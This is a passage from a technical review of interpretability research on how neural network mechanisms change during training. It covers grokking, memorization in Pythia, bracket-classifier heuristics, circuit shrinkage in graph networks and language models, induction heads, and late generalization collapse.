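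In the networks that lost the false labels, accuracy first rose on both the training and test questions, and only later did training accuracy drop to about 65%. The networks therefore generalized while they still retained the memorized labels. In the cleanup phase that Nanda and colleagues describe, test accuracy instead rose as memorization faded. The memorizing neurons in Doshi and colleagues' network must have interfered much less with unseen questions.

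Doshi and colleagues compared histograms of finished networks and found that those trained with weight decay had a higher proportion of general neurons to memorizing ones. Dropout had a similar effect. They describe weight decay as converting memorizing neurons into general ones, but a comparison of finished networks doesn't show that individual neurons changed roles.

With batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output by a learned factor, the low-IPR neurons remained, but their outputs carried less weight than those of the high-IPR neurons. A network can therefore stop producing memorized answers while keeping the neurons associated with them. Ablating those neurons would probably have little effect, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the neurons had never mattered.

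### A bracket rule that appears only on unfamiliar inputs

An old mechanism can also survive without helping on any training example. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data perfectly: checking whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and checking whether the brackets are properly nested. The out-of-distribution strings, such as "())(", have equal numbers of each bracket but are not properly nested, so the counting rule accepts them and the nesting rule rejects them.

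All 270 networks scored at least 99% on familiar strings. On unfamiliar ones, some one-layer networks followed neither rule and accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. This heuristic would score only 75% on the test of familiar strings, which has equal numbers of valid and invalid strings, because it accepts every valid string but also half of the invalid ones. These networks must therefore have used something else on familiar strings.

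Eighteen of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay followed the heuristic, while all 60 trained with weight decay followed the counting rule instead. Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic comes from a vestigial circuit, a mechanism that was useful early in training and that the network later learned to suppress only on familiar inputs. Weight decay would then remove this circuit because the training data no longer require it.

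Checkpoints give this account some support. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting went through periods when their out-of-distribution accuracy matched that of the first-symbol heuristic. When Li and colleagues could examine individual answers from saved networks, one-layer networks with this accuracy almost always followed the first symbol. But the periods they plot include only checkpoints that already scored at least 99% on familiar strings. The plots therefore show networks temporarily using the heuristic on unfamiliar strings, and it is still an inference that the heuristic helped on familiar strings earlier in training.

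Li and colleagues did not ablate the proposed first-symbol circuit. One could do so by blocking attention to the first bracket in the finished network, because in a one-layer network information about that bracket can reach the end of the string only through attention. If the vestigial account is right, the network should then follow the counting rule on unfamiliar strings too. As a control, one could block attention to the second bracket instead, which also removes one bracket from the count.

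The score in such a test would be easy to misread. Li and colleagues count an answer as correct if it follows the nesting rule, so first-symbol networks score about 55% and counting networks score 0%. Removing the heuristic to reveal the counting rule would therefore lower accuracy by about 55 points, and the heuristic would look useful even though it was blocking a more systematic rule.

The interventions concern heads that track where the nesting rule is broken. Forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens lowered accuracy on unfamiliar strings in networks where these heads consistently attended to violations. It raised accuracy on those strings in networks where the heads attended to violations or to the other brackets, depending on how the string ended. On familiar strings, accuracy fell by an average of only 0.6%.

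To explain the second result, Li and colleagues suggest that the heads are side effects of learning the nesting rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They reject the idea that the heads are harmful leftovers, because weight decay made them more common. Improved accuracy after ablation is therefore not enough to identify a vestigial circuit without evidence about when the component was useful.

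### Two grammar rules in one transformer

The bracket heuristic contradicts some of the training labels, so a network that kept it had to suppress it on familiar strings. Training puts less pressure on a network to suppress a rule that is always right on the training data. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* examines this situation in transformers that, among other tasks, turn statements such as "My walrus does move" into questions such as "Does my walrus move?"

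The training examples fit two rules for forming questions. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules disagree on "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". The linear rule wrongly moves "doesn't", while the hierarchical rule moves "does" and gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" The paper cites Murty and colleagues, who found in 2023 that transformers can begin to follow the hierarchical rule long after they have mastered the training data.

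*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* prunes attention heads and finds separate subnetworks for the linear and hierarchical rules. These subnetworks coexist throughout training, even when the full model behaves much more like one than the other. The late change in behaviour therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has lost the linear rule.

A targeted search could in principle assemble a subnetwork that the intact model never used. In the paper, however, the separate subnetworks disappeared when the training data included examples that only the hierarchical rule explains. So the search evidently doesn't find a linear rule in every trained transformer, and the ambiguous data seem to have preserved it. This comparison doesn't show whether the linear subnetwork affects the full model's answers. One could test that by removing the heads found only in that subnetwork and seeing if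 hierarchical accuracy improves.

### Zeroing memorized text in Pythia

Some memories remain useful to a language model because no grammar rule can predict the exact wording of a passage. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf et al., 2026) studies memorized passages in Pythia models. It counts a passage as memorized if the model, given the passage's first 32 tokens, reproduces the next 32 exactly.

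By step 10,000 of about 143,000, Pythia-1B could predict more than 80% of the tokens in these passages. Its score on a test of basic grammar first levelled off around the same time. Memorization and general ability therefore developed together rather than one after the other, as in grokking.

Passages could survive for different reasons, depending on how many copies were in the training data. For passages with more than five copies, updates from other text and from weight decay tended to undo the learning, and the repeated copies seem to have restored it. For passages with five copies or fewer, the other updates pointed in directions nearly unrelated to that learning and caused less forgetting.

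To locate the memories, Eichin and colleagues simulated training updates on the passages at successive checkpoints. Each parameter received a score of

−Φⱼuⱼ

where uⱼ is the amount that the update subtracts from parameter j, and Φⱼ is the average slope of the passage's loss with respect to that parameter during the update. A large negative score means that changing this parameter did much to lower the loss on the passage. They added up the scores from all checkpoints up to a chosen step, then set the highest-ranked parameters to zero in the finished model.

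With scores up to step 2,000, zeroing 0.02% of the eligible parameters brought the number of reproducible passages close to zero. With scores from later in training, zeroing 0.002% was enough. In a model with about a billion parameters, that is at most about 200,000 and 20,000 parameters, respectively. The smaller ablations raised the loss on other text by less than 0.1.

Eichin and colleagues always ablated the final model, so the steps refer only to when they collected the scores. Later scores may locate the final memories better, so the results don't show that the memories shrank to a tenth of their earlier size. Even information from the first 2,000 steps identified parameters that the final model needed for recall.

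Including the input embeddings made the ablations much less selective. Updates change the embeddings more than any other part of the model, so embedding parameters dominated the ranking. Removing enough of them to stop recall also damaged predictions on ordinary text, because the model uses the embeddings to represent the tokens in every passage. Eichin and colleagues therefore left the embeddings out of their main ablations.

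The test for recall is also strict. If an ablated model still predicted each token correctly 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would reproduce all 32 tokens only about 3% of the time. The model could therefore retain most of its information about the passages while reproducing almost none of them exactly. Even the intact models failed this test on 10 to 20% of the passages, although an earlier study had listed those passages as memorized.

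In Pythia-1B, Eichin and colleagues also removed individual attention heads from the layers that looked most important. After they zeroed head 0 in the first layer, the model could reproduce only six of the 64 memorized passages, but its loss on other text rose by about 0.25. They found no comparable head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more. A head in the first layer is unlikely to store dozens of unrelated passages by itself. It may instead help process the preceding words so that later layers can retrieve a passage.

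### Memorized facts and the path between them

A general procedure can still rely on memorized facts. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, using questions that combine two facts. To answer "Barack's wife is born in", a network can retrieve Michelle, the bridge entity, and then her year of birth. It could also memorize the answer to the combined question without using the separate facts.

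Researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities, together with many questions that required combining those facts. In one run, the network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. By then, it had correctly answered at most 9.2% of unseen questions that combined facts in new ways, using facts that had appeared in other such questions during training. It needed about 50 times as many steps to approach perfect accuracy on these unseen questions. Even after 2 million steps, it had not learned to combine facts that it had seen only on their own.

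Wang and colleagues tested when the network used the bridge entity by replacing an intermediate activation with one from a different question and checking whether the answer changed. They repeated this at checkpoints throughout grokking. The bridge entity was already readable in layer 5 when grokking began, but replacing the activation there had very little effect on the answer. The effect grew substantially as the network learned to generalize. They conclude that during grokking, the upper layers learned to retrieve the second fact.

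These interventions used combined questions from the training set, so their growing effect also shows that memorized answers stopped determining the output. The network could still store those answers in a weaker form, as it can in Varma and colleagues' theory.

Wang and colleagues attribute the change to how much each solution has to store. When training includes nine combined questions for every fact that can be combined, a network that memorizes everything has to store about 380,000 items. The two-step circuit needs at most two copies of the facts, one in the lower layers and one in the upper layers, or 80,000 items. The need for a second copy also explains why isolated facts fail as the second step, since training gives the network no reason to copy them into the upper layers.

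*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* argues that grokking only brings memorized facts into an existing path. Its evidence comes from a transformer that applies the same weights at different depths, so a fact learned once could in principle be used in either step. The network fitted its training data by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to recover the bridge entity for the held-out facts, which had appeared in training only on their own. It used the entity reliably only after about a million steps.

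The network reached the same pattern sooner, within 300,000 steps, when additional training examples included every held-out fact in combined questions, in both the first and second positions. When the facts appeared only in the second position, accuracy still rose late, but the correct bridge entity did not appear in the middle layers. Delayed generalization alone therefore does not show that a network uses the two-step path.

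The papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they track different questions in different architectures. Wang and colleagues used "grokking" for the point at which the network generalized to new combinations of familiar facts. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* used it for the later point at which the network could combine the isolated facts, when it could already have a path for the familiar ones.

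*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* identifies the path by decoding intermediate activations into words, without ablating them. Wang and colleagues found that the bridge entity could be decoded well before the answer depended much on it, so finding the same entity in grokked and non-grokked networks can't establish that both use it in the same way. Replacing activations, as Wang and colleagues did, would be a better test, including in the shared-weight transformer.

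*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* fine-tuned the network on 2,000 new facts and tested them in combination with old ones. Networks with the two-step pattern could often use a new fact in the first step straight away, but failed when they needed it in the second. They had memorized the fact and could recover the right bridge entity, but needed much more training to complete the answer.

### Forgetting chosen data before and after grokking

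If a general circuit and memorized examples occupy separate parts of a network, chosen memories should be easier to remove. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, tested this with machine unlearning, which tries to make a network behave as if it had never trained on certain examples. Using CIFAR-10 photographs, they compared an early-stopped checkpoint with one taken after a late rise in test accuracy.

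The later checkpoint of one architecture, a ResNet, correctly classified every training image but only 80.7% of test images. The early checkpoint scored 73.7% on test images, so the later one had generalized better, but it had also memorized more. Liang and Li tried to make both checkpoints forget 15% of the images in two classes. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy then fell on the images to be forgotten, the retained training images and the test images. A negative number means accuracy rose.

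| Unlearning method | Chosen, early | Chosen, grokked | Retained, early | Retained, grokked | Test, early | Test, grokked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher forgetting | 2.7 | 19.6 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| SCRUB | 0.9 | 20.5 | 0.7 | 10.3 | 0.7 | −1.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 10.8 | 29.1 | 4.0 | 19.0 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Gradient ascent and descent | 29.0 | 52.9 | 17.4 | 15.7 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Fine-tuning | −11.0 | 9.9 | 48.9 | 12.1 | 41.5 | 10.0 |

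Fisher forgetting, which adds noise to the weights that matter most for the chosen images, gives the best evidence for separate memories. It affected the chosen images much more in the grokked network than in the early one, and barely affected the retained images. SCRUB trains the network to keep its old answers on retained images and change them on the chosen ones. With SCRUB and plain gradient ascent, the grokked network lost more accuracy on retained images than the early one did. But its test accuracy barely fell, so it may have lost memorized details of those images more than its general ability to classify them.

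The advantage was weaker in a simpler convolutional network. The grokked version still ended with higher test accuracy, but it had started higher and lost more. Under SCRUB, for example, its accuracy fell from 64.9% to 27.9%, while the early version's fell from 51.7% to 23.2%. The claim that grokked networks suffer less damage therefore holds here for final accuracy, but not for the amount lost.

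Liang and Li also compared the weight changes for the chosen and retained images. In the ResNet, the cosine similarity between them fell from 0.999 before grokking to 0.426 afterwards. They attribute this drop to more modular representations. It may also have occurred because the early network still had general features to learn from both sets of images, whereas the grokked network had already fitted all the images. A more direct test for modules would be to ablate the components that matter for the chosen images and measure how much performance on the retained images falls.

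Their language-model experiment, with Phi-1.5, uses a looser definition of grokking. They call an example "locally grokked" if its loss hardly changed after the twentieth of 100 epochs. The model forgot these examples more easily than ones it learned later, but early learning is almost the opposite of delayed generalization, and the examples may just have been easier.

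## Whether late training merges, shrinks or reuses mechanisms

Researchers sometimes say that, late in training, a network "consolidates" what it has learned. This can mean that it merges mechanisms, shrinks them or reuses them, and each change would produce a different pattern under ablation.

| Change | Ablation early in training | Ablation late in training |
|---|---|---|
| The same mechanism uses fewer components | A small set of components fails when kept alone | The small set works alone, on the same inputs as the larger mechanism did |
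| One component comes to serve several functions | Removing it damages one task | Removing it damages several tasks but spares unrelated ones |
| One procedure replaces several heuristics | Removing each group of components damages only the inputs that its heuristic handles | Removing one shared group damages all of those inputs, and keeping it works even where the heuristics fail |

The first two changes can happen without the third. For example, a network could store the same heuristics in fewer neurons, or two heuristics could start using the same head to find numbers in the prompt. Only the third change, in the last row, would show that training had turned a collection of heuristics into a shared mechanism.

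### A shortest-path circuit with 73 connections, then 10

He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, give the clearest example of a mechanism that shrinks. They trained a graph neural network, which passes information between linked nodes, to find each node's shortest distance from a starting node.

The Bellman-Ford algorithm solves this problem by giving the starting node a distance of 0 and every other node a very large one, here 1,000. It then repeatedly updates each node v from its neighbours u:

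new distance of v = smallest value of (distance of u + length of the link between u and v)

If a node has one neighbour at distance 3 from the start, joined to it by a link of length 4, and another at distance 5, joined by a link of length 1, its new distance is 6, the smaller of 3 + 4 and 5 + 1. The network had two layers, one for each of two updates. Its design already took the minimum over neighbours, so it had to learn only how to add each link's length to the neighbour's distance and pass on the result. The test was out of distribution because the training graphs had at most six nodes and the test graphs had up to 200.

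He and colleagues treated each of the 18,240 connections between neurons as a component. They estimated each connection's importance by comparing activity on a normal graph with activity on a corrupted copy, then built circuits from complete paths between input and output. In the finished network, a circuit of 10 connections had a test loss of 0.0545, slightly better than the full network's 0.0578. Removing those 10 connections raised the loss to about 21,871.

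The full network already did well on the large graphs after about 1,000 epochs. But the final 10 connections did not work alone until about epoch 3,000. Searching the earlier checkpoints turned up larger circuits that did work:

| Epoch | Connections in the circuit | Test loss of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73 | 0.0578 |
| 2,000 | 31 | 0.0565 |
| 3,000 onwards | 10 | 0.0545 at the end of training |

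He and colleagues conclude that the extra connections were a necessary part of a general circuit, unlike the vestigial circuits that may survive in bracket-classifying networks. The final 10 connections failed early in training, which shows that the network needed at least some of the others at that point. It may not have needed all 63, because the search adds whole paths at a time and gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit.

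A simplified calculation shows how a connection can be necessary at first and dispensable later. Suppose the network passes a distance through hidden neurons that each multiply it by an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b. The distance arrives unchanged if the products ab add up to 1. One neuron with a = b = 1 can do this, and so can four neurons with a = b = 0.5. Removing any one of the four would make the distance 25% too small.

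He and colleagues trained with L1 regularization, which penalizes the sum of the absolute sizes of the weights. This penalty is 2 for the single neuron and 4 for the group, so training should favour the single neuron. A penalty on squared weights is 2 in both cases, so it would favour neither. The shrinkage may therefore depend on L1 regularization, and we can't assume that ordinary weight decay would also shrink a circuit that already generalizes.

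A variant of the experiment offers more direct evidence that training refined a working mechanism. In this version, the network also had to compare a node's existing distance s with the best distance n offered by its neighbours. It used the identity

min(n, s) = n − max(0, n − s)

If n is 7 and s is 5, the result is 7 − 2 = 5. The circuit had 20 connections at epoch 10,000 and 17 at the end of training. The 17-connection version did not work on its own until about epoch 18,000. The connections that training removed had helped with the same comparison.

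Four more runs of the main experiment, with different starting weights, produced circuits that did the same job with different neurons. But the networks in these experiments generalized almost as soon as they fitted their training data and had no visible heuristic stage. The results therefore support the claim that late training shrinks mechanisms, but they can't show whether it merges heuristics.

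### Training a language model to use a smaller circuit

L1 regularization puts pressure on the whole network. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, applied pressure to one behaviour at a time in finished language models. The method repeats four steps:

1. Rank the connections between attention heads and MLPs by their estimated effect on the behaviour.
2. Close the lowest-ranked ones, starting with 30% of those still open. A closed connection carries activity from a matched prompt that has a different answer.
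3. Train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, until the reduced model's output probabilities resemble the original model's.
4. Keep the cut only if accuracy stays within 5 percentage points and the model's perplexity, a measure of error on text, rises by no more than 5% on a separate set of prompts. Otherwise, undo the cut and try a smaller one.

The experiments covered eight models with up to 4 billion parameters and four behaviours: indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement, continuing a repeated pattern, and completing the documentation of a Python function. In 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour, the condensed circuits were smaller than those the strongest standard search found in the unchanged model, by an average factor of 8.1. When Senthil Kumar ran the same pruning loop without updating weights, the resulting circuits were larger than the condensed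 ones in 29 of 32 combinations, by an average factor of 7.4. So a better search can't explain most of the reduction.

Two controls suggest what ordinary late training might do. Training the adapter with every connection open hardly changed how widely importance was spread across the connections. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task, followed by a standard search, gave circuits about half the size of the originals but still 4.7 times as large as the condensed ones. Further training can therefore shrink a circuit somewhat, but reaching the condensed size required direct pressure to use fewer connections.

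For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit used 24 heads, while an equally accurate circuit from the unchanged model used 61. The smaller circuit kept all three main name-mover heads but dropped three of their eight known backups. This looks like the same mechanism with less redundancy. As further evidence, the standard circuit from the unchanged model contained all of the condensed circuit's connections in the median case, compared with 8% for random sets of the same size.

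Condensation did not merge different behaviours into a shared mechanism. After condensing each behaviour, Senthil Kumar repeated the standard circuit search for the other three. In all 12 pairings, the circuits stayed the same size in the median case, although some individual results changed. When indirect object identification was condensed, the same search found a circuit for it that was 16 times smaller than before.

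The remaining connections also depended on one another. Among the strong pair effects, 87% had a negative additivity gap. This is consistent with the connections forming a chain, but Senthil Kumar points out that one removal may erase most of the right answer's lead and leave little for the second to reduce.

Whether these circuits are sufficient depends heavily on what replaces the activity in closed connections. During condensation, the replacement is activity from a similar prompt. When Senthil Kumar used mean ablation instead, a 64-connection circuit for the documentation task in Gemma-3-1B scored 0%, as did a 512-connection one in Llama-3.2-3B. Another 512-connection circuit, in Llama-3.2-1B, still scored 92%. Some of the condensed circuits evidently need realistic activity from the rest of the model. Circuits from the unchanged models were similarly fragile when about as many of their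 connections were closed, so condensation did not create this fragility.

Counting connections also leaves out the computation inside each head and MLP. A single MLP can hold many arithmetic heuristics, so a model could use fewer MLPs for a task without changing the heuristics inside them. The compression also raised perplexity on a standard collection of text by a median of 9%, even though the method had limited the increase on its own test prompts to 5%.

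### Growing dependence on four heads

A mechanism can also become concentrated without an explicit penalty on the number of components. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports evidence of this from the network in which four first-layer heads looked mostly minor when ablated one at a time but were crucial together. The 51-million-parameter network was trained on simple stories. Some training texts contained a secret code, followed by other material and then a question about the code. The four heads helped retrieve it.

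The table shows accuracy on in-distribution questions before and after zeroing the four heads.

| Step | Intact network | Without the four heads | Drop in points | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 98.2% | 39.6% | 58.6 | 60% |
| 4,000 | 84.3% | 15.1% | 69.2 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 99.5% | 17.3% | 82.2 | 83% |

The drop in points kept growing, but the share of accuracy lost hardly changed after step 4,000. The drop was larger at step 10,000 mostly because the intact network scored higher.

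The earlier increase looks more like a real concentration of the mechanism. Zeroing all 16 heads in the first layer lowered accuracy to about 13% at both step 800 and step 4,000. At step 800, the four heads accounted for 58.6 of the 84.7 points lost, so the other 12 could apparently still perform part of the task. By step 4,000, the four heads accounted for 69.2 of the 71.4 points lost.

The step-800 results are hard to trust, however, because they conflict with other figures in the paper. The description of this run gives an accuracy of about 50% at step 800, not 98.2%. The ablation results also list an out-of-distribution accuracy of 93.9% at that step, while a later comparison gives 33% for this network. If the 93.9% is right, out-of-distribution accuracy fell to 22.1% by step 4,000 as dependence on the four heads grew, so a more concentrated mechanism does not necessarily generalize better.

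At step 4,000, removing the heads one at a time caused drops that add up to 36.6 points, while removing them together caused a drop of 69.2, so the additivity gap is +32.6 points. The heads therefore behave like partial backups, in that the others could still supply the code when one was removed. Their attention fits this explanation. Each head directed 14 to 27% of its attention to the code's position, while no other head in the layer directed more than about 6% there.

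Part of the gap may come from the ceiling on accuracy. The paper reports single-head ablations only for step 4,000, so we can't tell whether the heads became more or less interchangeable during training. We can't tell from the growing joint drop either, since it would also grow if each head became more important independently.

A second run from a different random seed used a broader circuit. At step 2,000, its accuracy was 52.6%. Removing four important heads from its last two layers lowered this to 27.3%, while removing random heads from those layers left it at 51.8%. Removing the first-layer heads with the same index numbers as the first network's four lowered it to 25.1%. By contrast, the first network at step 10,000 still scored 94.1% with all 32 heads in its last two layers removed.

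The paper concludes that both networks use the same four first-layer heads, and that only the second also uses heads in later layers. The overlap would be a strange coincidence, because head numbers have no fixed meaning across networks trained from different starting weights. The second network's ablations do not include a random set of first-layer heads, so removing any four heads from that layer might have done similar damage.

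The second network also generalized better, scoring 66% on out-of-distribution questions compared with 33% for the first, possibly because heads in several layers handle longer gaps and distractors better than first-layer heads alone. But the paper gives detailed ablations for only two of its six seeds, and the two networks may differ in many other ways. The comparison shows that a more concentrated circuit does not always generalize better, but it is not enough to show that broader circuits usually do.

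### One circuit for two graph tasks

A model's dependence on a few heads for one task does not show that those heads have taken on several functions. He et al. looked for this kind of reuse by training one graph network simultaneously to find shortest distances and to decide which nodes could be reached from the start.

A circuit of 11 connections was enough for both tasks, one more than distances alone required. Removing it made the distances useless and reduced accuracy on reachability to 82%, the score for calling every node reachable. One would expect this result if the two tasks shared a procedure.

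The weights revealed something cruder. The network calculated reachability with

score = 2.6463 − 0.2927 × distance

where "distance" is the network's internal value for the shortest distance, and a positive score means that the node is reachable. An unreachable node keeps a distance near its starting value of 1,000, so its score is strongly negative. But the score also becomes negative once the internal distance exceeds about 9. A reachable node at the end of a long enough path would therefore get the wrong answer.

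The tests did not reveal this shortcut because the full network classified every node correctly. When two tasks depend on the same components, then, the network may be using its answer to one task to solve the other. Ablation showed that the tasks shared a circuit, but He and colleagues had to examine the weights to learn how each task used it.

They also trained a larger network on seven graph tasks. The circuits for three tasks that use link lengths overlapped considerably, as did those for three tasks related to depth-first search, a method of exploring a graph. These overlaps are consistent with shared operations, but they were measured in fully trained networks. Removing one task's circuit at successive checkpoints and measuring the damage to the other six tasks would be more informative.

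### Attention heads that change function

The best evidence that heads in language models take on new functions comes from research on in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads, which continue repeated text, also play a major role in in-context learning generally. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose activations encode the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a function-vector head could encode the task of producing an opposite. The model could not copy the answer, "small", from the prompt.

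Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 language models. Learning from a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. But many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn.

During training, a head may switch from one function to another, or it may add a second function while keeping the first. To tell which happened, one could ablate the same head at early and late checkpoints and test the model each time on both copying and learning from examples. If the head had switched from copying to learning from examples, ablating it would hurt copying early and learning from examples late, whereas if it had added the second function, the late ablation would hurt both. Testing only on a mixture of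 tasks could miss the change, because the head would look important throughout.

In BERT's heuristic core, some old heads remained necessary after other heads had joined them, whereas Yin and Steinhardt describe individual induction heads turning into function-vector heads. An induction head is hard to call a heuristic in the usual sense, since it can copy sequences that never appeared in training, so these heads moved from one fairly general mechanism to another.

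Other heads keep their function for a long time. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* followed a 124-million-parameter model as its training data changed from one collection of English web text to another. The same five heads had the strongest induction patterns before the change and 8,000 steps after it. This evidence is limited to attention patterns, and a greater change in the data might have had more effect.

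### Competing strategies that share parts

A new mechanism can replace an old one and still use part of it. This is likely with induction heads, because they rely on an earlier layer. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes how a first attention layer adds information about the previous token to each position. A second layer can then find a position whose previous token matches the current one and copy the token there. Another strategy could reuse the first step without the second.

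*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a case in which in-context learning appears during training, then fades as a strategy that uses information stored in the weights takes over. The paper calls this "coopetition" because the two strategies compete but also help each other develop. Similarly, in the Markov-chain networks of Gibson and colleagues, the circuit for counting transitions and the later memorizing circuit used the same first attention layer.

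Ablating a shared component would do damage both before and after a change in strategy, so researchers would also need to ablate the parts that only one strategy uses. If ablating the parts specific to in-context learning stopped doing damage while ablating the shared component still did, the network would have changed strategy but kept using the shared component.

The direction of this change depends on the data. When the examples in the context matched the one in the query, training no longer favoured the weight-based strategy in the long run, and in-context learning persisted. The paper's mathematical model explains the original result as a competition in which in-context learning develops faster but training eventually favours the weight-based strategy. The strategy that dominates later in training is therefore not always more general, even when the strategies share parts.

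### Features that fade and features that grow

Ablating whole heads can miss changes in what they represent. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) looks for such changes with crosscoders, small networks trained to describe the activations of several checkpoints with one shared set of features. A feature is a direction in the activations that often corresponds to something recognizable, such as a word ending. With a shared set, researchers can compare how much each feature contributes at different checkpoints.

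In one comparison of three pretraining checkpoints, features for word fragments and features with no clear meaning faded, while detectors of grammatical patterns appeared and strengthened by the time the model had trained on 286 billion tokens. For example, the relative importance of a feature for the fragment "-ans" fell from 0.53 to 0.33 to 0.15 across the checkpoints, and that of a feature for "-ists", as in "capitalists", fell from 0.45 to 0.41 to 0.14.

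This could mean that many narrow detectors merge into a few general ones. If so, the new features should take over the function of the old ones, and removing a grammar detector late in training should damage the same predictions that removing the fragment detectors damages early on. Alternatively, the grammar features might handle other predictions, while the model recognizes word fragments in a way that the crosscoder no longer captures as separate features.

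The crosscoder's features must also miss some of what the model uses, because replacing a checkpoint's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the loss. The increase was usually less than 0.2, but it was about 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart in training. An increase of 0.35 means that the model gives the right token about 30% less probability on average (geometric mean).

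### Generalization that collapses long after grokking

Continued training can also undo the gains from grokking. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy began to rise rapidly after about 100,000 steps and peaked at about a million. It then collapsed while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this anti-grokking and report a similar collapse in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition.

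They say accuracy fell back to chance in both cases, but the description of the digit network's training curve gives a final value of 0.5. Chance is 10% with ten digits, so this network kept much of its ability to classify new images.

Varma and colleagues produced ungrokking by removing training data, but this collapse occurred with the dataset unchanged. With a weight decay of 0.01, however, the digit network's test accuracy fell only slightly after its peak and then stayed nearly level for a long time. One possible explanation is that, without a penalty on weight norm, memorizing weights can keep growing after a general mechanism has formed.

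Prakash and Martin diagnosed the collapse from the weights. They shuffled the entries in a layer's weight matrix, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement but keeps their values. They then examined the shuffled matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. For ordinary random weights, these fall within a known range. An eigenvalue far outside that range, which they call a correlation trap, indicates that a few weights have become extremely large.

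Neither of the digit network's two hidden layers had any traps before or at peak test accuracy. After the collapse, the first layer had 7.5 on average and the second had one. The strongest input pattern in the first layer had also changed from a smooth ring to something like the digit 8. Prakash and Martin take this as a sign that the network had memorized particular examples or typical shapes. But the network with weight decay also developed traps, two in the first layer and one in the second, while losing little accuracy. So the presence of traps isn't enough to predict how much generalization will worsen.

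One of the comparison measures does use ablation. It sets 10% of the weights to zero and records how much the outputs change on the training examples. This measure stayed fairly flat as the collapse approached, which is unsurprising because a network can handle its training examples equally well with a general mechanism or with memorized answers.

More targeted ablations could show whether the general mechanism survived the collapse. In the digit network, one could zero the extreme weights after the collapse and test the network on new images. If accuracy recovered, the general mechanism would still have been there, hidden by newer memorization. In modular addition, one could identify the key frequencies at peak test accuracy and keep only those in the collapsed network's output. A low restricted loss would mean the Fourier circuit had survived but no longer determined the answers, while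 a high one would suggest further training had damaged the circuit.
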